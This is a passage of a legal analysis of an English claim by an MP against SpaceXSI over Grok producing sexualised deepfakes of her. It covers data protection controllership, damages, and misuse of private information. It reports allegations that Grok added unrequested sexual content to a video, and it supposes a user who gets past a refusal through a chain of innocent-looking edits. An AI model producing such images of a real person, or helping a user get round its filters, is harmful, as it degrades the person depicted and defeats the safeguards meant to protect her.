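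Grok fits that description well, but the example does not cover what happens when a member of the public gives the application a photograph of a third person, which is where Asato's case starts. The phrase "a lot of" also leaves some processing unaccounted for, and SpaceXSI would say that this is the part in dispute.

The ICO distinguishes overarching decisions, which make somebody a controller, from day-to-day operational ones. Overarching decisions include which types and categories of data to use, and from what sources. A user who picks a photograph of Asato has chosen one item, whereas SpaceXSI decided that Grok would accept photographs of real people and take them from posts on X. A court could reasonably regard the company's choice as more basic, though the user's choice brought Asato into it.

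Developers objected to this analysis when the ICO consulted on it. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* records 16 responses, five of them from the technology sector. Developers accepted that they were controllers while building their models, but said that once other organisations were using the models, they had too little influence to be more than processors. The ICO kept its position, replying that a developer's decisions about training data, model design, safeguards and distribution can determine how the model later handles data. It also refused to treat developers as processors when they use a customer's data to improve their own models.

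That dispute was about business customers, such as a law firm that uses a model to summarise documents. A law firm can ask the developer questions, negotiate and choose another supplier. Someone who tags @grok under a photograph controls little beyond what they type. If the ICO doubts that businesses have real control over closed models, it has more reason to doubt that the people who used Grok in January had it. In SpaceXSI's favour, many of these users wanted something its terms prohibited, whereas a law firm's purpose is usually acceptable to the developer.

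### One picture, stage by stage

Suppose a user replied to a photograph of Asato on X, tagged @grok and asked it to show her in a bikini, and Grok replied with an altered picture.

SpaceXSI was almost certainly the sole controller when it collected pictures and trained the model on them. No user had asked for anything at that stage, so the argument about prompts does not apply, and developers told the ICO that they accept responsibility for training. This helps Asato only to a limited extent, because she would need to show that her own data were in the training set, and a breach in training would not by itself make the company responsible for a particular picture from January.

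When a user replied to a photograph and tagged Grok, the user chose the photograph, but the company had decided that tagging Grok would make the system retrieve it, and had built the means of doing so. The retrieval is most naturally described as under their joint control. Asato's complaint about images "from across the internet" could also mean that a user gave only her name and the system searched for pictures of her. If so, the company had a much larger part in it, because its system chose the pictures.

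The company's argument is strongest, and the answer least certain, when it comes to generating the picture. The user chose the subject and the bikini, while the company chose the model, the system prompt, the filters and whether to rewrite the request. According to *Russmedia*, parties can be joint controllers without agreeing on a plan if their decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect on the purposes and means. The court took that test from a 2023 judgment, so it is only persuasive authority, but it describes the position well because neither the user nor the company could have made this picture without the other's choices.

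A judge who agreed would still need to identify the company's own purpose, as in *Jehovan todistajat*. Running and promoting a popular image service is a plausible one. If the judge saw that as only providing what users asked for, the judge could find at this stage that SpaceXSI was a processor.

The UK GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity, so a user who made a picture of Asato in the app and showed it to nobody might have no duties under it. If SpaceXSI were not a controller either, nobody would owe Asato a controller's duties for that picture, which would be an odd result. The regulation's preamble says the UK GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for household processing, though they may do so as controllers or as processors. The household exemption does not help a user who had Grok post the picture in public.

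Putting personal data on a web page is a separate act of processing. The user decided where @grok's picture would appear, and SpaceXSI decided that Grok would publish its answers there automatically. Of the operations, posting most resembles *Russmedia*, but SpaceXSI's position looks weaker than Russmedia's because Russmedia published what a user had written, while @grok published what Grok had made. SpaceXSI could say that X, a separate company with the same owner, published the reply. That might make X a third controller, but it would rule out SpaceXSI only if SpaceXSI had no say in what the @grok account did, and Asato says SpaceXSI controls the account.

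A picture that a user made in the app and then shared is different, because the user saw it and chose to press "Post". X provided the platform, and SpaceXSI provided the button. Under *Fashion ID*, SpaceXSI may well not be a controller for that posting, even if it was one when Grok made the picture.

Storing the images is also processing, and users' prompts don't cover it. The defence reportedly refers to pictures that the company "allowed to remain available" after removing others. If SpaceXSI looked at pictures of Asato and decided which ones should stay online, it made a decision about her data for its own reasons, and no user made that decision for it. SpaceXSI might say that X stores the pictures and that it only reviewed them, but the argument that users made the decisions still seems to have little support for this operation.

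### Whether added content changes the answer

If Asato proves that Grok added features to the video of the assault that the user hadn't asked for, SpaceXSI would struggle to call itself a processor for those features, because it wasn't following the user's instructions when it added them. The user would still bear some responsibility for starting the process, but the added features would move the case away from joint control and towards sole control by the company for those features.

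A controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, and it does not have to foresee every result. An employer that uses faulty software to calculate wages, for example, is still the controller of the wrong figures. The ICO itself observes that generative models do things their developers did not plan, and SpaceXSI might argue from this that nobody determined those features. But by choosing to have a system fill in what users leave out, the company chose a means of processing, including the risk that the system would fill in something terrible.

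The allegation matters less to whether SpaceXSI is a controller than the attention it has received might suggest, because Russmedia was a controller even though it added nothing to the advertisement. If every detail of the video matched a user's request, SpaceXSI could better argue that it was no more to blame than the user and that it was a processor when Grok generated the video, but its case on training, posting and storage would be no stronger.

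### What follows if the company is a controller

If the court found that SpaceXSI was a controller, Articles 5, 6, 9 and 21 would apply to it, but Asato would still have to succeed on at least one of them to show that it had broken the law. Her claim under Article 25, on data protection by design, also depends on whether SpaceXSI was a controller.

Article 6 may be the simplest to apply, because its list of lawful grounds is fixed. Asato did not consent. The contract ground covers only a contract with the person whose data is processed, or steps that person requested before making one, so SpaceXSI cannot rely on its contract with a Grok user. That leaves legitimate interests, which allows processing necessary for the interests of the controller or a third party unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them. SpaceXSI could point to users' freedom to mock a politician. That is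 at least arguable for the picture with the hammer and sickle, but it is very hard to imagine it working for the chloroform video, so the result could differ from one image to another.

Article 9 is stricter. It prohibits the use of data revealing political opinions, or concerning a person's health or sex life, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It is unclear whether these pictures contain such data. The CJEU held in *Russmedia* that data about a person's sex life remain sensitive even if they are untrue, but a reader could have believed the advertisement in that case. A picture that everybody knows is invented reveals nothing about Asato's sex life, and a swastika added by Grok hardly reveals her politics. The company's point about implausible pictures could therefore help it here. Article 9 is more likely to cover a realistic video of a sexual assault than a bikini picture,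 which may not concern her sex life at all.

Article 21 lets people object to processing that a controller bases on legitimate interests, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Asato said publicly on 12 January that she had not consented. It is not clear from the reporting whether that counted as an objection to the company, or whether she sent it one directly. An objection could matter for any pictures Grok made afterwards and for those the company left up.

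Article 5 sets out the basic principles and requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that it has complied with them. The CJEU treats this as placing the burden of proof on the controller, which could help Asato as much as any of the substantive rules. Her lawyers have said they know little about how Grok works, and only SpaceXSI has the records. If it is a controller, it will have to show what it did to make the processing lawful.

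## Whether the users' fault releases a controller from paying damages

Even if the court finds that SpaceXSI was a controller and broke its duties to Asato, the company could still try to blame the users. Article 82 of the UK GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers damage because of an infringement. But Article 82(3) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* exempts a controller that proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. SpaceXSI could argue that the event was a stranger's request for a degrading picture. The press has not reported that the company pleads this exemption.

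The controller is exempt only if it proves that it was not "in any way" responsible, so even a small share of the responsibility defeats the exemption. A judge who thinks the users far more to blame than the company might still have to order the company to pay.

Asato has to prove some things too. *Art 82 (1) GDPR* (Lambert, 2026), a commentary on the *juris* case, lists three conditions for compensation: an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. Because a causal link is required, unlawful training alone would not entitle her to compensation for the chloroform video.

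### Hackers and careless staff

The CJEU has considered the exemption where outsiders caused the harm and where a company's own staff did.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered an attack by outsiders in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). Hackers broke into the computers of Bulgaria's revenue agency in 2019, and personal data held there appeared on the internet. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody would misuse her data, or blackmail or even kidnap her. The agency replied that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by people who did not work for it.

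The court held that a controller is not exempt from paying damages merely because a third party caused the damage. It noted that the EU's lawmakers had deliberately added the words "in any way" to the regulation during drafting, and concluded that the exemption must be strictly limited. But a criminal's breach is attributable to the controller only if the controller made it possible by failing in its own duties. Even a controller that did fail is exempt if it proves that its failure did not cause the damage.

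SpaceXSI could use that reasoning, since Grok's users do not work for it either. But the hackers broke into a system that was closed to them, whereas Grok's users typed their requests into a service built to take requests from users, and Grok made the pictures. The court also took its definition of "third party" from Article 4(10), which excludes controllers. If the users were joint controllers with SpaceXSI, they were arguably not third parties, and a different part of Article 82 deals with controllers who share responsibility.

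In *juris* (2024), a German lawyer told a legal publisher to stop using his data for marketing, but it kept sending him mailshots. The publisher said that it had a system for handling objections, that individual employees had made mistakes, and that preventing every mistake would cost too much. The CJEU rejected this defence, holding that a controller has to make sure its staff follow its instructions, and that the right to compensation would be much less effective if a controller could avoid liability by blaming an employee. Kliemt.blog (2024), an employment law blog, concluded that employers can be liable even when an employee ignored their correct instructions.

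*juris* helps Asato less directly, because SpaceXSI doesn't have the authority over its users that an employer has over its staff. It would apply if the company blamed an engineer for a faulty filter. It also suggests that a written rule, such as SpaceXSI's ban on pornographic likenesses, is a weak defence without some means of enforcing it.

Neither judgment binds an English court, because the CJEU gave both after 2020, but they still carry considerable weight. In *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025), Lord Justice Warby said in the Court of Appeal that it makes "good legal sense" to follow settled CJEU case law on the GDPR, other things being equal, because Parliament chose to keep the same wording. The High Court has to respect that approach. Warby also relied on the Bulgarian case, but only to decide what counts as damage, so the Court of Appeal has not endorsed that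 case's reading of the exemption.

### Misuse that the company could foresee

According to Slaughter and May, Asato's lawyers say the principle behind her claim is that "AI developers must answer for the way that they design their tools". The closest provision in the UK GDPR is Article 25, which requires controllers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to protect personal data, both when they decide how a system will work and while it is running. What is appropriate depends on the available technology, the cost, and how likely and serious the risks are.

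Article 25 also bars a controller from making personal data accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Asato could use this rule against @grok, which posted its pictures in public threads automatically. SpaceXSI might answer that the user intervened by tagging the account, but "the individual" more naturally means the person whose data it is.

The CJEU said in the Bulgarian case that a court judging whether measures are appropriate should first identify the risks and how serious they are, then ask whether the measures match them. The court has to examine what the measures did in practice, not just what the controller intended, and the controller has the burden of proof. The case concerned the security duties in Articles 24 and 32, but Article 25 uses the same phrase about appropriate measures, so an English judge would probably take a similar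 approach.

The risk in Asato's case was easy to identify because users had been making the same kind of request about other women for nearly two weeks. If a reasonable filter would have blocked their requests, its absence helped cause the harm. A controller with a duty to install that filter cannot blame the users alone, however badly they behaved.

The January block on pictures of people in revealing clothing is some evidence that a filter was feasible. According to a Dutch ruling, which Offlimits published in translation, X announced the block for the Grok account on 14 January, about three days after the requests for images of Asato began. Adding the block later does not prove that the earlier system broke the law, but it weakens any claim by SpaceXSI that such a block was impossible or too expensive.

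Poor design alone is not enough for compensation. The Court of Appeal found it hard to imagine anyone recovering compensation for an infringement that involved no processing of their data, though it did not have to decide the point. Asato therefore needs to connect Grok's design to what Grok did with pictures of her. That should not be difficult if she proves her account of what happened in January.

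### A user who defeats the safeguards

Suppose instead that Grok refused to undress Asato, and the user then requested a series of innocent-looking edits that together produced the same picture. If SpaceXSI had tested for tricks like this and blocked those it reasonably could, the user would resemble the Bulgarian hackers much more closely. The CJEU accepted that the GDPR requires controllers to manage risks, not to eliminate them, so one determined user's success would not show that the safeguards were inadequate.

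In that situation SpaceXSI might not have breached Article 25. It would need the exemption mainly for Article 6, because a controller with no lawful basis for altering a photograph breaks that article however careful it was. Asato could reply that the event that harmed her was Grok making and posting the picture, and that SpaceXSI is responsible for its own system in at least some way. A judge could reasonably decide for either side, but the exemption has its best chance on this version of the facts.

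SpaceXSI would need evidence for it, most of which only the company has:

- The prompts for each image. Several refusals followed by a disguised request would help the company a great deal, while a single plain request would probably sink the argument.
- The system prompt and filters in use that day. If the system prompt was as permissive as Asato alleges, the user may have had little to defeat.
- Tests from before the images were made, and records of how quickly the company fixed the weaknesses it found.
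- Evidence that competing products accepted the same requests, contrary to what Asato's lawyers allege.

The company also has a better argument for an image made after the measures announced on 14 January than for one made on the 11th. But the Dutch ruling quotes a *Guardian* article of 16 January, whose reporters had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. They could post the results on X without any sign of moderation. Safeguards that failed in this way two days after the announcement may not count as reasonable.

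### Compensation for distress

Asato does not need to have lost money to claim damages, because Article 82 covers "non-material damage" and section 168 of the Data Protection Act 2018 confirms that this includes distress.

*Farley* is the leading English case on how much distress a claimant has to show. A pension administrator posted more than 750 Sussex Police benefit statements to out-of-date addresses. Hundreds of officers sued, many saying they feared criminals would get their details. The High Court struck out all but 14 claims because the other officers could not show that anyone had opened the envelopes.

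The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that a claimant need not prove that anyone else saw the data, and that data protection law sets no minimum level of seriousness for damage. But to get compensation for fear of misuse, the claimant's fear must be objectively well founded, judged by what the claimant knew or should have known at the time. The court also left open the possibility that fleeting annoyance is not damage.

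The administrator has since obtained permission to appeal, and the question before the UK Supreme Court in *Michael Farley and 431 others v Paymaster (1836) Limited* is whether a threshold of seriousness applies. The answer matters less to Asato than to the police officers, because she complains of pictures that strangers made and shared, and distress at a video of one's own staged sexual assault would pass any plausible threshold. A threshold could still matter for the mildest pictures if the court considers them one by one.

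Damages for data protection breaches are usually small. Gordons LLP's *Compensation for data protection breaches* (2026), a law firm's review of English awards, lists awards from £250 to £18,000. The smallest was for an email that confirmed what its recipients almost certainly knew already. A woman received £3,000 after police disclosed her allegations against her former husband and he found out about them. The largest award went to two businessmen, who received £18,000 each over a report that falsely accused them of funnelling illicit cash to the Kremlin. Awards tend to be much higher when the claim also involves misuse of private information, as Asato's does.

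The CJEU held in *juris* that Article 82 compensates people for damage and does not punish the controller, so proving five infringements that caused the same distress would not bring a larger award than proving one. SpaceXSI could easily afford any sum in this range. It probably has more to lose from the compliance order and from the court's reasoning, which other people shown in Grok's images could rely on.

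### Who pays, and who pays them back

The users' share of the blame matters much more after Asato has been paid. Under Article 82(4), when several controllers are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for all of it. Under Article 82(5), a controller that has paid in full can recover the others' shares from them.

In a hypothetical example, a court values Asato's distress over one picture at £10,000 and holds the user 70 per cent responsible and SpaceXSI 30 per cent. Asato can collect the whole £10,000 from SpaceXSI without finding the user. SpaceXSI can then claim £7,000 from the user, which leaves it paying £3,000. If the user is anonymous or has no money, SpaceXSI bears the full £10,000.

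If the user was 95 per cent responsible, SpaceXSI would still owe Asato £10,000, although it could try to recover £9,500 from the user. The exemption applies only if SpaceXSI's own share of responsibility is zero, in which case it owes her nothing. Showing that users were mostly to blame could therefore save SpaceXSI a lot of money in a dispute with them, but it would not reduce what Asato can collect from the company.

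Article 82(5) lets a controller recover compensation only from other controllers or processors. A user who made a picture purely for personal use may be neither, in which case SpaceXSI could not recover anything from that user under the article. The user's share of responsibility for the video might also be smaller if Grok showed Asato's clothing being pulled up without being asked to.

SpaceXSI might have to pay damages even if the court decided that it was only the users' processor. A processor is liable if it breaches the regulation's duties for processors or acts "outside or contrary to lawful instructions" from the controller. Sexual details that nobody requested would probably fall outside those instructions, and an illegal request may not count as a lawful instruction.

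### Why an indemnity does not bind the victim

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. Online services often make users promise to cover claims that arise from their use of the service, and xAI has tried to enforce such a clause against an American user.

A clause like that cannot stop Asato from suing. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in October, are an agreement between the company and "you", meaning anyone who accepts the terms or uses the service. Under English contract law, two parties cannot impose obligations on a third person who has not agreed to them. Asato is suing as the person in the pictures, and her rights come from data protection and privacy law, not from a contract with SpaceXSI. Even if she has a Grok account, a promise to cover claims arising from her own use would not extend to pictures that strangers made. The terms also send disputes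 between the company and "you" to courts in Texas, but that clause is likewise aimed at people who use the service.

An indemnity, too, is useful only if the company can owe somebody money. SpaceXSI would pay Asato first and then claim the money from the user, much as under Article 82(5). A contract might entitle the company to the whole sum and its legal costs, whereas Article 82(5) gives it only the user's share. That would depend on the terms each user had accepted in January, and on whether a court would enforce so broad a promise against a consumer.

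## Misuse of private information when the image is fake and a user asked for it

Asato's second claim, for misuse of private information, does not depend on who the data controller was, but she has to persuade the court that fake pictures can contain private information about her and that SpaceXSI itself misused it. A judge would take the privacy question first, because if the pictures contain nothing private, it does not matter who chose them. Slaughter and May noted in June that no English court had applied this branch of law to generative AI.

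### The two-stage test

Much of the modern law comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Campbell v MGN Limited* (2004). In 2001 the *Daily Mirror* revealed that the model Naomi Campbell was a drug user, and published details of her therapy and a photograph of her leaving a Narcotics Anonymous session. The judges held by three votes to two that the paper should not have included the therapy details or the photograph, as the Law Gazette's *A model case?* reported. Campbell won even though she was so famous that one judge called her face "instantly recognisable", so Asato's public role does not defeat her claim at the outset.

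Judges now apply a two-stage test. They first ask whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If she did, they then ask whether other interests, usually freedom of expression, outweigh it. The UK Supreme Court called this test well established in *Bloomberg LP v ZXC* (2022). It held unanimously that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy about the investigation until they are charged.

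For the first stage, judges use a list of factors from the Court of Appeal's *Murray v Big Pictures UK Ltd* (2008), also known as *Murray v Express Newspapers*, a case about photographs that an agency took of J.K. Rowling's small son in the street. They consider:

- who the claimant is
- what the claimant was doing, and where
- the nature and purpose of the intrusion
- whether the claimant consented, and whether the publisher knew or could infer that there was no consent
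- the effect on the claimant
- how and why the publisher came to have the information.

The list assumes a real event. Its second factor is of no use here because Grok invented the scenes, so Asato was not doing anything in them and they did not happen anywhere. The factors about purpose, consent and effect apply equally to fakes and photographs, and they mostly favour her. She had not consented, and from 12 January she had said so in public. If the system prompt did include the instruction to "assume good intent", the company had instructed Grok to infer that she had consented.

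### What viewers would believe

At the first stage, SpaceXSI argues that sensible viewers would understand the images it left online to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, and "fictitious" means that the scene never happened. Only "implausible" depends on how convincing the picture is. A picture of Asato in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets, fits all three descriptions, but a photorealistic picture of her in a bikini is only AI-generated and fictitious, because the scene is plausible.

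The setting also helps the company, because someone who saw a picture in the original thread could see the request and the @grok account name, and was unlikely to mistake the picture for a photograph. But anyone could save the picture and post it elsewhere without that context.

IBTimes UK reported that Grok's output ranges from animated or obviously synthetic pictures to highly photorealistic ones, so the court will probably have to look at each image.

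SpaceXSI's plea has a more basic problem, which is that it concerns the people looking at the pictures, whereas judges assess privacy from the claimant's position. *Bloomberg v ZXC*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, quotes the Supreme Court's test, under which the expectation of privacy is that of "a reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities" in the claimant's place who faces the same publicity. A reasonable woman could expect strangers not to publish a video that shows her being sexually assaulted, even if she knew that everybody recognised it as fake.

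Whether viewers think the picture is real is still relevant, since a picture they take for real is likely to hurt the claimant more. But it is one of several considerations, and SpaceXSI's argument depends on it being decisive.

### False information and obvious fiction

English privacy law can protect false information as well as true information. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Canadian singer Loreena McKennitt sued a former friend over a book about their friendship. The friend argued that McKennitt could not claim privacy in passages she said were untrue. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and held that the test is whether the information is private, not whether it is true or false. Otherwise, a claimant would have to go through an intimate story line by line and confirm which parts were true to protect them.

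*McKennitt* rules out the argument that the images cannot be private merely because they are fictitious, but not the argument that they cannot be private because they are *obviously* fictitious. Readers of a memoir are meant to believe it, so a false passage about somebody's health or love life still purports to reveal something. A picture that nobody believes doesn't, and its subject has nothing to confirm or deny. SpaceXSI could reasonably argue that such a picture insults its subject but conveys no information about them.

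Libel law offers the company some support by analogy. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), a Sunday newspaper had printed pictures of two soap opera actors' faces on other people's bodies in pornographic poses. The article made clear that the pictures were fakes. The House of Lords held that the actors had no libel claim, because an ordinary reader who read the article would not think they had posed. SpaceXSI's "reasonable and sensible persons" resemble that ordinary reader.

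The actors in *Charleston* sued for libel, before the modern wrong of misuse of private information existed, so the case does not decide whether they would have a privacy claim today. Libel law protects reputation, and a picture that nobody believes does little harm to a reputation. Privacy law also protects other interests, including dignity and a person's control over intimate parts of her life.

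The line between privacy and defamation has also become less clear. *Bloomberg v ZXC* partly concerned the damage that news of an investigation does to a person's reputation, and *Privacy, defamation and ZXC v Bloomberg* (2022), an academic article, argues that the decision moved the privacy action "firmly into defamation's domain". Asato could argue that privacy law now covers harms that claimants once had to pursue in libel. SpaceXSI could respond that if a court uses privacy law to protect reputation, it should also consider how a sensible reader would understand the image, as it would in libel.

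### Why pictures are different from words

Judges have long treated photographs as more intrusive than a written account of the same facts, as in *Campbell* and *Douglas v Hello!* (2005). *Douglas* concerned unauthorised photographs of the wedding of the actors Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones. The Court of Appeal explained that a photograph does more than convey facts, because it makes the viewer a spectator, and in some cases a voyeur.

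This reasoning is the best available answer to the argument that the images are fictitious. Someone who watches the chloroform video learns nothing about Asato's life but still sees a figure with her face being sexually assaulted. People can watch the video for that purpose even if they know it is fake, and many who ask for such videos presumably know how Grok makes them.

Asato made a similar point about the bikini pictures when she launched her claim, telling the Associated Press (2026) that nobody could "walk up to me in the street and strip me". The comparison is powerful but inexact, because someone who stripped her in the street would expose her actual body, while Grok drew a body and attached her face to it. That difference matters a great deal if privacy law protects only real facts about a person's body, but much less if it also protects her choice about how other people see her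 undressed.

Some authority supports the wider view. Chambers and Partners' *Instagram privacy claim succeeds against unknown parties but fails against named parties* (2023) describes a judgment in favour of a woman who had kept her university life separate from her home life. The judge held that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in her photographs, and of some control over how third parties shared and used them. Asato could argue that putting her photograph into an image generator is such a use. But she is an MP, and many of the available photographs of her were probably taken for publication. According to JURIST, the worst video began as a television interview.

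Asato's solicitor told Computer Weekly that the image looks "exactly like you" and that its "very purpose" is to degrade or harm you. The first point limits the claim to close likenesses, which excludes crude cartoons and probably some of the pictures SpaceXSI calls implausible. The second is riskier for Asato, because the user was the one who wanted to degrade her. Purpose is one of the *Murray* factors, so relying on it may help her show that the pictures were private, but she may still need another way to connect the misuse to the company.

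### Why the bikini pictures and the video may come out differently

The video of the assault is Asato's strongest case at the first stage. It concerns sex and violence, which are among the most private subjects, and footage showing her face puts the viewer in the position that worried the judges in *Douglas*. SpaceXSI's implausibility plea, as Claims Journal reports it, does not cover the video, and the press has not described any other response to the privacy claim over it.

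The outcome for the bikini pictures is harder to predict, because they show less and people wear bikinis in public. Misuse of private information also requires a minimum level of seriousness, which the data protection claim does not as the law now stands. In *Underwood v Bounty*, the High Court held that a person's name, gender and date of birth did not reach that level, according to DLA Piper's *Important High Court judgment impacting the viability of data breach and misuse* (2022). Digitally undressing a woman against her will is much more serious than reading her date of birth, so a photorealistic picture of Asato in a bikini, made from a photograph in which she was clothed, should probably reach it, though one that looks like a cartoon may not.

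Her claim is weakest for the pictures with a swastika or a hammer and sickle. Their message is political, and they reveal, or appear to reveal, very little about her private life. Even if she got past the first stage, she would face the strongest freedom of expression arguments at the second, because courts give people a lot of room to ridicule politicians.

Freedom of expression is much less likely to protect the bikini pictures and the video. SpaceXSI could describe them as a response to Asato's politics, since users made them after she had criticised the use of AI to undress women, but someone can disagree with an MP about AI without publishing a sexual picture of her. In *Campbell* the judges separated what the newspaper needed for its story from what it did not, and decided that it did not need the photograph.

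### Warren and Smith: the need for an active misuse

If some of the images are private, Asato still has to show that SpaceXSI misused the information. The main obstacle is a pair of High Court decisions by Mr Justice Saini about companies that lost customers' data to criminals.

In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued a retailer after hackers broke into its computers and exposed his name, address, phone number, date of birth and email address. The judge struck out his claim for misuse of private information. 4 Pump Court's *Warren v DSG Retail Ltd*, a barristers' summary, quotes the judgment as saying that a misuse can be unintentional, "but it still requires a 'use': that is, a positive action". The judge compared the retailer to a father who carelessly leaves a window open. If a burglar climbs in and steals the son's bank statements, it makes little sense to say that the father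 misused them.

Claimants' lawyers tried to get round this in the High Court case *Graeme Smith & Others v TalkTalk Telecom Group PLC* (2022). In 2014 dishonest staff at an outside contractor exploited a customer portal that the telecoms company TalkTalk had designed, affecting up to 21,000 customers. In 2015 hackers used a flaw in outdated software to reach the records of another 156,959. The regulator fined TalkTalk £100,000 for the first incident and £400,000 for the second. The claimants, most of whom said their details had ended up online, rewrote their case to stress what TalkTalk had actively done. It had built the portal, given the contractor wide access and published the vulnerable web pages, and they alleged that it knew of the danger when it did so.

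Saini J struck out this claim too. He said the question was whether the conduct was "a misuse by the defendant of the information", not whether it was an act or an omission, because a clever lawyer can describe almost any omission as an act by going back a little further in time. Creating a weakness that lets criminals misuse information is not itself a misuse, even if the company knows criminals are exploiting it. The judge called the case "a negligence action masquerading as a claim" for misuse of private information, and said that complaints of this kind belonged in data protection law.

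Asato's complaints about Grok's design closely resemble the claim that failed against TalkTalk in *Smith*. Computer Weekly's interview with her solicitor describes misuse of private information as "akin to negligence", which is close to the label that defeated the TalkTalk claim. Her data protection case centres on design, but under *Smith* a permissive system prompt or a missing filter is not a misuse of private information on its own.

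The two decisions do not bind other High Court judges, who nevertheless usually follow each other's decisions unless they have a good reason not to. Two other High Court decisions in 2022, one of them *Underwood*, applied the reasoning in *Warren*. In October 2021, a county-level judge had let Ticketmaster customers add a similar claim after a hack, on the basis that *Warren* was distinguishable or arguably wrong. Saini J considered that criticism in *Smith* and kept to his view. Asato would do better to distinguish these cases than to argue that they are wrong.

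### Whose act it was to make and post the picture

Asato has a good basis for distinguishing these cases. The criminals who took TalkTalk's data used it themselves, for example by phoning customers and pretending to work for the company. In Asato's case, the user supplied a request and usually a photograph, and the company's system altered the photograph and published the result. In the burglary example, the father would be in a similar position if he had fetched the bank statements at a stranger's request and then displayed them publicly.

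SpaceXSI's most promising reply is that the user misused the information, using Grok as a tool, much as someone might use an ordinary photo editor. The comparison works best for a picture that a user made in the app and then chose to share.

The argument that users chose the images is weak for those posted by the @grok account. Publishing private information is the most common way to misuse it, and an account that SpaceXSI allegedly controls published these pictures under its own name. A newspaper that prints a private photograph is not excused because a reader suggested it, though the reader may also be at fault. If Asato proves that the company ran the account, she doesn't have to show that the company thought of the pictures.

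Making a picture that nobody publishes is less certain to count as misuse. In *Gulati v MGN* (2015), a phone-hacking case, the High Court awarded damages for listening to people's voicemails as well as for the articles that followed, so publication is not essential. But those journalists had learned real secrets. Nobody learns a secret when a computer makes a fake picture from a public photograph, so Asato would have to argue that turning the photograph into sexual material is a misuse in itself. That is a bigger step for a judge than finding that a public post is a misuse.

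### Whether an automated act counts

No SpaceXSI employee chose to publish a picture of Asato. The company could argue that a "positive action" requires a human decision, and that a machine answering millions of requests does not act in that sense.

*Warren* does little to support this argument, since the judge accepted that a use can be unintentional. SpaceXSI would find more support in another libel case, *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009). The High Court held that Google had not published the defamatory extract in its search results, partly because the search ran automatically and nobody at Google helped choose the words. Before anyone complained, Google had only facilitated the publication.

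This differs from the Google case because Grok produced a new picture, whereas Google's software copied words from somebody else's page. SpaceXSI also decided in advance that @grok would post its answers without anyone checking them. A company that sets up a machine to publish whatever it makes has taken a positive step towards each publication, even if it can't predict what the machine will make. If automation were a defence to misuse of private information, a publisher could avoid liability by removing its editors.

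A judge could still hesitate to treat setting up the system as the relevant act, because a similar argument failed in *Smith*, where the claimants looked to TalkTalk's earlier conduct for something active it had done. Asato should therefore rely on the post itself as the misuse. The decision to automate posting would then be the reason for attributing the post to the company, and the claim would not rest on the design alone.

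### Whether the company had to know

*Smith* partly settles whether knowledge matters. A company that has not itself used the information is not directly liable for misuse of private information just because it knows of somebody else's misuse. The scale on which users were already making such images is therefore not enough for this claim. Saini J left open whether a company might be liable with the wrongdoers if it shared a common design with them, a separate basis for liability with its own requirements.

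The other question is whether a company that has used the information must also have known that it was private. Unintentional use can count as misuse, which suggests that the company need not have meant to intrude on anyone. But misuse of private information grew out of the law of confidence, and in *Campbell* Lord Nicholls described a duty that arises when a person "knows or ought to know" that information is private. SpaceXSI might argue that nobody there knew about the picture of Asato until she complained.

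The difficulty with that argument is the phrase "ought to know". A company can realise, without seeing a particular picture, that a sexualised image of a real woman made at a stranger's request is likely to invade her privacy. Knowledge is easier still to prove for the pictures that SpaceXSI reviewed and left up. The company can hardly say it did not know about those, so it has to argue that they were not private.

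### What added content changes

If the court accepts that the company misused Asato's information by posting the picture, it does not matter who thought of each detail, so she does not need to prove that Grok added any.

The allegation about added content matters if the court sees Grok as the user's instrument. A judge might accept that a user who asks for a bikini picture and gets one has misused Asato's information through Grok. That would be much harder to accept if the user asked for something else and got a video in which her clothing was pulled up. The user did not choose that part, so only SpaceXSI could have misused her information in creating it. SpaceXSI could argue that nobody misused it because nobody intended the result, but *Warren* does not require intention.

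Added content could also make the video more private, since lifting Asato's clothes makes the scene more plainly sexual. It may not do so in every picture. Some of the images gave her exaggerated breasts. If Grok added that detail unasked, the company would be more clearly responsible for the picture. But the company could also say that the exaggeration made the picture less believable, and on its argument her privacy claim weakens as the picture departs from what she really looks like.

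## When English law blames the supplier of a tool for what its users do

SpaceXSI could answer both of Asato's claims by arguing that Grok is a tool and that its users committed any wrong. English judges have heard similar arguments since the 1980s from providers of cassette recorders, search engines, online marketplaces and, most recently, an image generator. Those cases concerned copyright, libel and trade marks, so they don't decide a privacy or data protection claim, and the press has not reported that SpaceXSI relies on any of them. But a judge with no closer English precedent is likely to ask which of these businesses SpaceXSI most resembles.

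### A machine that the buyer takes home

The company would probably start with the House of Lords' decision in *C.B.S. Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc* (1988). Amstrad made a cassette recorder with two decks, which let people copy tapes at home. The record industry argued that Amstrad could not lawfully make a machine the public would use to infringe copyright, or at least could not advertise it in a way that encouraged copying.

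Home copying was a serious problem for the industry because anyone could copy a £5 or £10 recording for less than £1. In 1984, shops sold an estimated 40 million recordings and 70 million blank tapes. Lord Templeman, who gave the leading speech, estimated that there were two infringing copies for every authorised one. He also accepted that copyright owners could rarely detect home copying and that suing one copier would deter few others.

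Amstrad won anyway. Copyright law prohibits "authorising" somebody else's infringement, but the House of Lords held that authorising means granting, or purporting to grant, the right to copy. Amstrad had given its buyers the power to copy but not the right, and it had no control over how they used the recorder after the sale. The High Court had taken a similar view in 1982 in *CBS Inc v Ames Records and Tapes Ltd*, about a library that lent records and sold discounted blank tapes. The judge said that somebody who enables, assists or even encourages copying has not authorised it unless they also claim the authority to permit it.

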